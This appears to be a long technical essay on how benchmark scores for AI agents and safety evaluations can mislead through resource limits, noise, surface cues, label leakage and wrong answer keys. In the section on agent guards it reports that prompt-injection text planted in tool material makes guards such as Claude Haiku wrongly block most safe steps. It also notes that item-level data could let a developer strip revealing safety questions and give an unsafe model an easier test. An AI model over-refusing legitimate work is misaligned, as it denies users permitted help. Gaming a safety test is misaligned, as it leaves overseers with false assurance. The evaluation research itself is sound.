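Anthropic measured the effect in early 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands. According to ZenML, a software company that catalogs such studies, Anthropic ran the same tasks with six resource settings, and agents scored six points higher with the most generous setting than with the strictest. Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Raising them further let agents succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries.

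Crashes caused by a brief peak in memory use are plainly a scoring artifact. The second effect is harder to classify, because working within tight limits is a real skill that a benchmark could reasonably test. Anyone comparing two models needs to know that both had the same limits.

SWE-bench seems less sensitive to memory. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems. That is a small increase, but developers often announce improvements of two or three points.

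Chance alone can produce a difference that large. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models. A score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they used. The variation remained even at the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but doesn't correct for a memory limit that affects every run.

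Reported scores also cover different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model solves 75% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed how they set its limits. For version 4.0, they ran every task with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that don't affect the final scores. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

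OpenAI proposes that benchmark builders stop harvesting tasks and have experienced developers write new ones. This would avoid published solutions and descriptions that cover only a third of a change, but it wouldn't by itself produce good tests. People wrote Terminal-Bench's tasks for evaluation, yet *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (31%). OpenAI found about the same share in SWE-Bench Pro, although the two audits used different standards. Repairing the Terminal-Bench tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the agents' order almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.958).

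## Safety benchmarks whose answers can be guessed from surface cues

When a coding agent copies a published fix, its log contains the command that found it. A model that answers a multiple-choice safety question may output only a letter, so nobody can tell from the output whether it knew the answer or guessed it from the wording. The case that a shortcut has distorted a score therefore rests on an argument with four steps:

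1. A cue predicts the correct label in the test data.
2. The model can detect the cue in its input.
3. The model relies on the cue when it answers.
4. Its score therefore misstates the construct.

A surface cue can predict a benchmark's labels without distorting a model's score. In the fraud team's mix of harmful forum prompts and harmless textbook prompts, for example, only the forum prompts might have a date in the file. The date would then predict the label perfectly, but no model could use it if the test script sent only the text of each prompt. Forum slang does reach the model, but the model may ignore it and judge each request by what it asks for. Even a model that reacts to slang may have an accurate score, if it would have recognized the same requests as fraud without the slang.

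Each step in showing that a surface cue makes a benchmark score misleading needs its own evidence. A simple classifier can show that the cue predicts the label, but its success isn't evidence that any other model detects or uses the cue. To find out whether a model detects the cue, researchers can give it only the part of the item that contains the cue. To test whether the model relies on the cue, they can change only the cue and see whether the answers change. To show that the score is misleading, they need results on items where the cue doesn't help, and a reason to think that the cue isn't part of the ability being tested.

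### WMDP-Bio: answers without questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon, but leave out the most sensitive details. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. They don't argue that a model with a high score could help, because it may know the facts without being able to combine them.

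The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard by training models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used WMDP-Bio to measure how much the models had failed to learn, but found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

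They then gave three other models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8%. Three independent random guesses would all be right on only 1.6%, or about 20 questions. Even with these scores, the models would all be right on only 14% if their successes were unrelated. The actual figure is more than twice that, so the models tend to get the same questions right.

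Contamination probably does not explain the highest score, which came from Llama 3.3 70B, because that model's reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released.

Models can detect information about the answer in the options, but that information may be biological content rather than a surface cue. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses multiply. The correct option is the longest of the four, but it also accurately describes how influenza copies its genome. A model that prefers long answers would choose it, and so might a model that knows enough virology to recognize the statement as true.

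The filtered models help to separate these explanations. If length and phrasing were enough to answer the 405 "shortcut" questions, removing biology from the training data should make little difference. The models in this table received both the questions and the options:

| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
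| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 8.5 points on the rest. The unfiltered model must therefore have used knowledge of biology to answer many of the shortcut questions, which supports the objection. The difference between the two drops is less meaningful, because the unfiltered model started further above random guessing on the shortcut questions. In both groups, the strong filter removed about half of the model's advantage over random guessing.

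Surface cues probably matter too. The strongly filtered model still got 49% of the shortcut questions right, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing, although ordinary biology left in its training data may explain some of that. More suggestive evidence comes from a failed experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on documents that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology. They hoped to suppress the dangerous knowledge further, but scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions. Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting.

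The 868 remaining questions form a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust, which is less open to guessing. However, removing every question that three models can answer from the options alone also removes questions they answered because they knew the subject. The remaining questions are therefore harder, which partly explains the unfiltered model's lower score on the subset.

Hiding the options avoids this problem. In another version of the test, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with the option "Both A and C". On the other 1,076, the filtered models did no better than random guessing. This is better evidence than the multiple-choice results that filtering worked, though the format is also harder.

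The length cue came from how the options were written. Experts probably add qualifications to make the right answer defensible, which a wrong answer doesn't need. Experts who review one question at a time would miss the pattern, as they would in GPT-4's inference data.

Because these cues raise scores, they don't undermine Li and colleagues' inference from a low score, but they make it risky to conclude from a score of 40% that a filtered model has kept much of the hazardous knowledge. They may also affect the choice of safeguard. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activations on hazardous topics, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, even in the robust subset, but slightly worse when the options were hidden.

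### TruthfulQA: three formats and a habit of saying no

TruthfulQA began as a test in which models wrote their own answers. Lin and colleagues supplied several correct and incorrect reference answers for each question, many of them paraphrases of one another, so that graders could match a wide range of responses. A multiple-choice version then reused these answers, with one correct option and usually four or five incorrect ones.

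The paraphrases did little harm at first, because the original scoring method measured the probability a model gave to each answer separately. Many evaluators later began to show a model all the options together and ask it to choose, which made the paraphrases much easier to exploit. Suppose two options for a question about swallowing watermelon seeds are different wordings of the claim that watermelons will grow in your stomach. A model can rule out both without knowing anything about digestion, because only one option can be correct.

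TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden, compared with roughly 20% for random guessing. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, where they acknowledged that the flaw could have inflated scores and released a new version. It offers only the correct answer and the best incorrect one, so there are no paraphrases to eliminate.

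Other cues remained in the new version. Namjoo and colleagues applied their six surface features to its 790 pairs of answers and classified 68.9% of the answers correctly without the questions, compared with 50% by guessing. They also cite Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83%. That model may have used knowledge as well as style, as with WMDP-Bio. The six features measure only negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, not whether a statement is true.

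Most of the signal comes from negation. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, while "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy falls to 58.2%.

Namjoo and colleagues accept the objection that a negative answer is often the right response to a question about a misconception. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, "nothing in particular" is correct because the superstition is false. A model that has learned to doubt myths has some of the ability that Lin and colleagues meant to test.

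This is a good defense of the negations in individual answers, but it doesn't justify treating the score as a general measure of truthfulness. A model that denied everything would do well on questions about myths but badly on questions about surprising facts. A test also needs questions where the denial is false, so that it can distinguish knowledge from doubt.

Namjoo and colleagues built such a test from 131 new questions about misconceptions. The true answers are short positive statements, and the false ones are longer, open with a negation and include a hedge such as "probably". They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, using nine language models to turn the text into numbers, and asked each classifier to pick the true answer from each new pair. Here are five of the nine:

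| Model behind the classifier | Ordinary factual questions | Reversed cues | Reversed cues, after training on a cleaned subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 64.1% | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT | 53.4% | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.3% |

The Llama-based classifier chose the false answer nearly three times out of four. Some of the false answers are hard to read because they assert a myth in negative wording. One example in the instructions for writing them begins "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads". But awkward wording can't explain why five of the nine classifiers did better on the same questions, by more than chance would explain, after training on a version of TruthfulQA with weaker cues. Training on a random subset of the same size didn't produce these gains.

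There is therefore direct evidence that some classifiers trained on TruthfulQA rely on the cues. But there is no particular reason a chatbot that only takes the test would associate "no" with the correct option, unless it has seen the data. Removing the pairs with the strongest cues also left the ranking of 14 open models much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915, which is within the range that removing random pairs produces.

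These cues cast the most doubt on the claim that a detector trained on TruthfulQA has learned to recognize falsehood. Scores from the older multiple-choice version are also suspect wherever evaluators showed all the options together. The two-option scores still seem usable for comparing models on popular misconceptions, though Lin and colleagues' GPT-3 filter may have biased them. The paraphrases became a problem when someone reused grading material as answer options. The negations come mainly from the benchmark's choice of subject.

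### MSSBench: photographs from two sources

Some requests are safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to practice running while standing on a clear walkway or at the edge of a cliff. The paper's benchmark, MSSBench, tests whether models that accept images can tell safe situations from unsafe ones. Its chat section has 1,200 cases and pairs each request with one safe image and one unsafe image, so the wording of the request can't reveal the label.

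The images in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark can give away the answer because the safe and dangerous ones come from different sources. The researchers took the safe photographs from COCO, a standard collection for computer vision research. GPT-4o proposed an activity that would be safe in each scene, then described a situation where it would be dangerous. The researchers searched Bing for photographs of that situation and picked the most suitable one by hand. Three of the researchers checked that each image fitted its label, but this check didn't cover technical differences between the two sources.

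In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, published in November 2026, Barrios and Barrios audited MSSBench and several similar benchmarks. They found that 93% of the safe chat images measure at most 640 pixels on their longest side, while 72% of the unsafe ones are larger. Labeling every image over 640 pixels unsafe gives the right answer in 82.3% of cases. A classifier using only file properties, such as dimensions, file size and JPEG quality, has an AUC of 0.879.

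They also asked seven commercial models to label each case "safe" or "unsafe". To control for the cue, they made a smaller set of 88 pairs in which the two images have similar dimensions and the file classifier doesn't favor the correct answer.

| | All 1,200 cases | 88 controlled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
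| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 66.5% |

Only one of the seven models clearly beats a rule that uses image size and ignores what the picture shows. On the controlled pairs, the rule fell to chance, while no model lost more than about three points and most gained slightly. This suggests that the models were not using image size.

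Other tests also suggest that the models did not rely on image size. A model that did would make more mistakes on large safe images and small unsafe ones. Barrios and Barrios checked this for five models, leaving out the two Claude models because they had no per-image results for them. None of the five showed a clear drop on either kind of image, and all were 7 to 14 points more accurate on small unsafe images than on other unsafe images. The researchers also resized and padded every image to the same dimensions and retested four small open models. The AUC of the two best fell only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.846 and from 0.860 to 0.853, and the other two improved.

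MSSBench chat therefore has a very strong cue, but there is little evidence that the tested models depend on it. The cue is still a serious problem for anyone who trains a safety classifier on these images, since the classifier could learn to rely on image size, just as a detector trained on HaluEval can learn to flag long answers. The cue also means that a score of 80% alone is poor evidence that a new model understands dangerous scenes.

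Controlling the cue changed the ranking of 14 open models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the full set and the 88 pairs. One model rose from 13th to 5th. Some reshuffling would happen with any set this small, and among the commercial models, differences of up to 4.5 points could be due to chance. The controlled pairs may also still contain surface cues. A file classifier trained on them had an AUC of about 0.60, and web photographs may differ from COCO's in style.

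A correct label also doesn't mean that a user gets a warning. Barrios and Barrios gave two of the small models 150 pairs from the chat section with no mention of safety, as a user might ask. When scoring the images for risk, both models had rated the unsafe scene as riskier in at least 92% of these pairs. But in their ordinary answers, one model warned of a risk for 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones, and the other warned for about a quarter of each. Testing ordinary answers is closer to the original test, in which Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the models' ordinary replies.

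### When the request reveals the label

The audit found a cue with a larger effect in the other section of MSSBench, which tests models that direct household robots. Zhou and colleagues wrote safe and unsafe versions of tasks such as placing, heating or dropping an object. They made a task unsafe by changing the object, the place to put it or the state of the room. Changing the object or the place also changes the instruction, so the safe and unsafe scenes have differently worded instructions in 230 of the 380 pairs.

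In these 230 pairs, 12 of the 14 open models separated safe from unsafe cases fairly well, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.82, but 10 of the 14 did better with the image removed. In the 150 pairs with identical instructions, no model's AUC exceeded 0.60. A few did slightly better than chance when the two scenes in a pair were compared directly, so they detected some of the difference.

The two groups contain different scenes, and those with identical instructions may be harder for other reasons. This is still much stronger evidence than the image-size rule that the score is misleading. A model directing a robot can legitimately use the instruction, and some instructions are dangerous in any room, but Zhou and colleagues define the task as one where the request's safety should be hard to judge without the image. A good overall score on this section is therefore weak evidence that a small model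 would notice a hazard in the room.

HoliSafe, another benchmark in the audit, includes pairs in which a safe and an unsafe request share one image, so the image can help tell them apart only in combination with the request. It added little. The best AUC from the request alone was 0.914, and seven of the 14 models did better without the image than with it. Barrios and Barrios conclude that HoliSafe scores shouldn't count as evidence of visual reasoning about safety. They found a similar pattern in MOSSBench, where the request alone gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.88. Scores on these benchmarks may still show that a model can recognize a risky request, which is useful for a chatbot but not enough for a robot that has to notice its surroundings.

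## Finding artifacts in a finished dataset

Barrios and Barrios found that HoliSafe's requests reveal its labels, using only the released file. Several other tests work on finished data. Some need only the items, and others need a record of the answers that many different models gave.

### Hiding part of each item

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the partial-input baseline into four steps:

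1. Decide which part of the item to keep, such as the answer options without the question.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.

If the score is well above what guessing the most common label would give, some items can be answered without the hidden part. It's easier to skip the third step and give the reduced items to an existing model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP-Bio's answer options. A high score is still informative, but a low one is ambiguous because the model may just be bad at handling incomplete questions. A newly trained model has had the chance to find whatever cue is there.

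Many benchmarks have no training set, so the researcher has to make one by cross-validation. This means dividing the items into, say, five *folds*, training a classifier on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each fold has been used for testing. Related items must stay in the same fold. If the fraud team has split a forty-message conversation into forty items with the same label, a random division puts about 32 of them in training. The classifier can learn the name of the company being defrauded from those items and use it to label the other eight. The researcher could then mistake the high score for evidence of a cue that runs through the whole dataset, even though the name appears in only one conversation.

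Matched pairs cause the opposite error. If every request appears once as safe and once as unsafe, a classifier that has memorized a request from its safe version will call the unsafe version safe too. It can then score below chance on a dataset where requests don't predict the label.

A high score on part of an item shows that a model could do well while ignoring the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do ignore it, using SNLI, the inference dataset whose hypotheses give away many labels. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% without the premise and 91% with it. They took test items that a classifier had got right from the hypothesis alone or from simple word patterns, then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her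 ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, and the new premise has her on its back in the Sahara.

A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer and get nearly all of these items wrong. A simple classifier that represented both sentences as short runs of words did roughly that, scoring 16%. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, so it had learned to use the premise even though its training data didn't require it.

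Srikanth and Rudinger describe RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited items as consistently above 70%, but by their own figures it was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral item into an entailed one. This group has 50 items, so the drop is too large to be noise. Crowd workers had often made neutral hypotheses by adding a detail such as a reason, so RoBERTa may have learned to treat added detail as unsupported even when the premise supports it.

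### When the baseline finds nothing

It's natural to read a low partial-input score as a clean bill of health. Feng and colleagues built a dataset to show why it isn't. They put one code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of words determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
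| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a classifier that reads only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing about the label from the code word. A model that reads both can memorize the nine combinations of code words and score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

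Real benchmarks aren't built that way, but Feng and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% of items right. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised its accuracy to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The most similar training examples are captions of children smiling at cameras, so the classifier answers "contradiction".

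Feng and colleagues consider the extra word useless to a person and therefore an artifact, which seems a bit strong. Children in photographs do tend to smile at the camera, and in another of the paper's examples the added word is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Some of the 15% may be weak but reasonable inference. Either way, a test that hides the whole premise would have missed this pattern.

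A failed baseline rules out only the cues that its classifier could have learned from the part of the item it was given. A stronger classifier may find more. A report that a dataset "passed" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the classifier and the input it was given.

### Testing one feature at a time

A partial-input baseline can show that the answers give something away without showing what. To find the cue, a researcher can test features individually, and the simplest features are words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard formula from statistics:

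z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label. z measures how surprising the observed share would be if the word were uninformative.

Suppose half of the fraud team's prompts are labeled "should refuse", so p₀ is 0.5. The word "urgent" appears in 64 prompts, and 44 of those (68.75%) have that label. The numerator is 0.6875 − 0.5 = 0.1875, the denominator is √(0.25/64) = 0.0625, and z is 3.0. If "urgent" were unrelated to the label, a z at least that high would occur by chance about once in 740 times.

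If the prompts contain 5,000 different words and the team tests them all, about seven will reach a z of 3.0 by chance. To account for this, Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With an error rate of 1% and 5,000 tests, z has to reach about 4.6, so "urgent" doesn't qualify.

Now suppose the team collects four times as many prompts in the same way, and "urgent" appears 256 times, 176 of them in prompts to refuse. The share is still 68.75%, but z rises to 6.0, well above the threshold. The team's habits are the same, but the larger dataset makes their effect detectable. Gardner and colleagues argue that any bias in how people write items will produce more and more detectable cues as a dataset grows. In their model, a writer who comes up with prompts at random but discards half of the harmless ones containing "urgent"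 ends up with two-thirds of the word's appearances in harmful prompts, however many prompts the writer produces.

The same property makes the test oversensitive on big datasets. A word that appears 10,000 times reaches the threshold of 4.6 even if just 52.3% of its appearances have the label. A researcher therefore needs both z, which indicates how sure one can be that a correlation exists, and p̂, which measures how useful it would be to a model.

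Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, setting p₀ to one-third because the dataset has three labels. They found many more suspicious words than earlier work had, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which had the highest z for the neutral label. This fits the workers' habit of adding reasons. They then gave a trained model single-word inputs. Words with a high z raised its probability for the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z did. This suggests that the model had learned even the weaker cues, although one-word inputs are so unlike real items that the effect on actual scores could be much smaller.

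### Should a single word ever be informative?

Setting p₀ to the share that guessing would give assumes that, in a test of language understanding, no single feature should help predict the label. Gardner and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and give the example of "amazing" in a movie review. Most reviews with that word are favorable, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in sarcasm or after a negation, and doesn't judge by the word alone. They accept that a company sorting real reviews should use the correlation, but they think benchmark builders should remove it when testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

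Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a correlation between a word and the label is a poor guide to what threatens a model's reliability. A word can correlate with the label even though changing it would never change the correct answer, as "landlord" might in a collection of forged-signature prompts. Conversely, if deleting "not" always reverses the correct answer but "not" appears equally often in true and false statements, its z-statistic will be near zero even though the label depends on it. Since nearly every feature correlates with the label at least slightly, Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the subject has to pick out the correlations that matter.

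*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are relevant but don't determine it. It argues that the second type is more common in language tasks. "Forge" is an example of the second type. Replacing it with "verify" makes the landlord prompt harmless, so a model should take the word into account. But a request to explain how banks detect forged signatures also contains the word and is fine to answer.

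This objection seems right for most safety benchmarks, where some words are evidence of harm. The z-test is still useful, because listing the 50 highest-scoring words takes minutes, and a person can then check whether changing each one would change the correct answer. Changing "forge" often would. If the list also includes "Answer:" or a stray file name, something went wrong in the pipeline.

### From a cue to a decision

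Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) organize these questions into an audit with three levels. At the first, researchers check whether a crude rule that uses only the cue predicts the labels. At the second, they check whether a guard's decisions correlate with the cue. At the third, they change the cue, keep everything relevant to safety the same, and see whether the guard's decision changes. A positive result at one level is only a reason to test the next.

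They applied all three to AgentDojo-Traj, another part of the ToolSafe data. It contains 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe, from agents working in four domains. In many of the records, an attacker has planted text in material the agent reads.

For the first level, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that predicts a step's label from the tool's name, ignoring the user's request, the history and the tool's settings. It gives each tool its most common label in the training data, and gives unseen tools the most common label overall. The table reached an F1 of 0.901 and a balanced accuracy of 0.925, while flagging every step would give an F1 of about 0.45. The tool name predicts the label so well because 40 of the 51 tools each have only one label, and those tools account for 776 of the steps.

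The test behind the 0.901 F1 already kept all steps from an interaction in the same fold, but steps from the same domain still appeared in both training and test data. Holding out a whole domain at a time lowered F1 to 0.495, barely better than flagging everything.

Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain, so the table had nothing to look up for the rest. The drop therefore doesn't predict that guards will fail in new domains, but it does show that the data has to be split in a way that matches the claim. Someone who trains a guard on these records and reports 0.9 from mixed domains has no evidence yet about a domain the guard hasn't seen. The lookup result also doesn't make tool names a flaw, since a tool that sends money is more dangerous than one that reads a calendar.

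The second level used a tag that AgentDojo's attack templates place around the planted text. The tag appears with all the unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. The researchers compared safe steps with and without the tag, which kept the true label constant. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly blocked 74% of the tagged steps and under 1% of the untagged ones. ToolSafe's own guard, TS-Guard, wrongly blocked 9.7% and 6.0%, respectively.

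Haiku's gap may not be caused by the tag. Unlike the untagged steps, the tagged ones come from records in which somebody planted text, and a cautious guard might block them for that reason.

Only the third level can separate these explanations, and the guards differed there. Haiku responded more to changes in the cues than to a neutral control change. The other guards largely did not. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, had shown a gap of about ten points at the second level, so a guard can show a correlation of that size without depending on the cue. The researchers picked Haiku for this test because its correlation was the strongest of seven, so the result shows that such sensitivity exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. They also had no independent reviewers confirm that the changes left the right answer the same, so some of Haiku's changed decisions could be legitimate.

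### Questions that behave unlike the rest

All the methods so far begin by naming a possible cue or hiding part of the question. Another approach looks for strange patterns in models' results on each question. This requires results for individual questions, but leaderboards usually give only totals. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, argue that developers should release results for each question, and have started a public collection. They point out that test designers in education have long checked questions this way, and that a useful warning sign is a question on which good performers do no better than poor ones, or do worse.

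*Item response theory* turns this into a model. In its basic form, each AI model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which says how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The software estimates all of these numbers together from the table of right and wrong answers. Here is what the formula gives for three questions of difficulty zero:

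| Question | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates models well (a = 2) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Separates them poorly (a = 0.5) | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Rewards weakness (a = −2) | 88% | 50% | 12% |

A wrong answer key can produce the pattern in the last row, because better models more reliably avoid the wrong answer that the key marks as correct.

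Truong and colleagues, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), took a similar approach with simpler statistics, flagging suspicious questions for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real problems. Some were scoring artifacts. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the correct answer is "$4.00" but the grader accepts only "4". Corrections can greatly change an individual model's ranking. Stanford (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second after the researchers revised a benchmark.

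The method assumes that one ability explains most of the results. If a benchmark mixes two abilities, a good question about the less common one will look broken. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) drops this assumption and lets each question depend on several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten about safety and six about reasoning, without labeling which were which. The fit produced two main dimensions, and the researchers looked at the questions behind them and found that one corresponded to safety and the other to general reasoning.

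Scores on several safety benchmarks didn't follow the pattern their names suggest. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores tracked reasoning much more closely than safety. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any stereotype about age matters. A low score may therefore mean that the model relied on stereotypes or that it failed to follow the question.

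Scores on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge also correlated more with reasoning ability than with safety, but negatively. Ai2 counted failure to provide the knowledge as the safe outcome, so stronger reasoners scored lower, and a model can look safe just because it doesn't know the answers.

Other benchmarks turned out to measure more than one thing. WildJailbreak includes harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Scores on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless ones correlated with reasoning. In HarmBench, scores on ordinary harmful requests correlated with safety, but scores on requests to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics did so much less. A developer who stops a model from quoting lyrics will raise its HarmBench score without changing how it responds to a request for a phishing email.

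Ai2 doesn't call these benchmarks flawed, and the results don't prove that they are. The results are correlations across one set of a hundred models, all released by March 2025, and don't show why a given model missed a given question. The number of dimensions also depends on which benchmarks are included. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted similar statistical models to eight safety benchmarks, with no reasoning tests among them. According to a post about the study, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), safety split into three dimensions: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and judging harm from context. HarmBench and another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, gave such similar results that running both adds little.

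BenchMIRT is useful for showing which questions a score depends on. A plain average predicted the ranking of models on unseen questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. Ai2 warns that someone could use this information about questions to remove the most revealing safety questions and give an unsafe model an easier test.

### When models agree that the key is wrong

The crudest way to find wrong answer keys is to look for questions where many models agree on an answer other than the official one. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in a preprint of December 1, 2026, which EconoTimes describes in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. In 69 cases, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was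 wrong in 63 of those cases, and the other six remain unresolved.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP counts what a country produces, and the import adds as much to spending as it subtracts from net exports.

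Even when the key was wrong, the models' shared answer wasn't always correct. It matched the researchers' judgment in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the remaining two, the experts preferred a third option, and in the other, no option was fully correct. Replacing the key with the models' shared answer would have introduced two new errors.

Unanimity also missed most of the known errors. An earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all 12 models opposed the old key in only 34 of them. A single model that matches the wrong key, by mistake or through memorization, breaks the agreement. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which presents that review, found errors ranging from missing context to simple parsing mistakes, where the source gave B as the answer and MMLU recorded C.

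If unanimity catches 40% of wrong keys in general, as it did with the 85, then the 63 it found imply a total of roughly 158 among the 5,406 questions, or 3%. The real figure is probably higher, since experts and models both find the obvious errors first.

The same precision is unlikely elsewhere, because models learn from similar data and make similar errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When two models both gave answers that the key marked wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% if their errors were unrelated. Some of those shared answers will be correct and the key wrong, but hardly all.

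When strong models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the test is easy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and this check flags eight of them. On an easy test, the models might all make the same mistake on one of the 980 sound questions, so eight of the nine flags would be real errors. On a hard test, they might share a mistake on 5% of the sound questions, which would produce 49 false alarms, and only 14% of the flags would be real errors.

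*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical benchmark questions on which eight answers all agreed. These unanimous answers differed from the key 13.4% of the time on MedQA and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. If the key were at fault in every MedXpertQA disagreement, 23% of all the questions in that set would be wrong, which is hard to believe of a set written to be difficult.

Given Yue and Vance's work, agreement among all runs is very good evidence of a label error on MMLU and weak evidence on harder tests. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) understates this by concluding that agreement is a reason to review a label but isn't evidence of an error. Agreement doesn't replace reading the question in either case.

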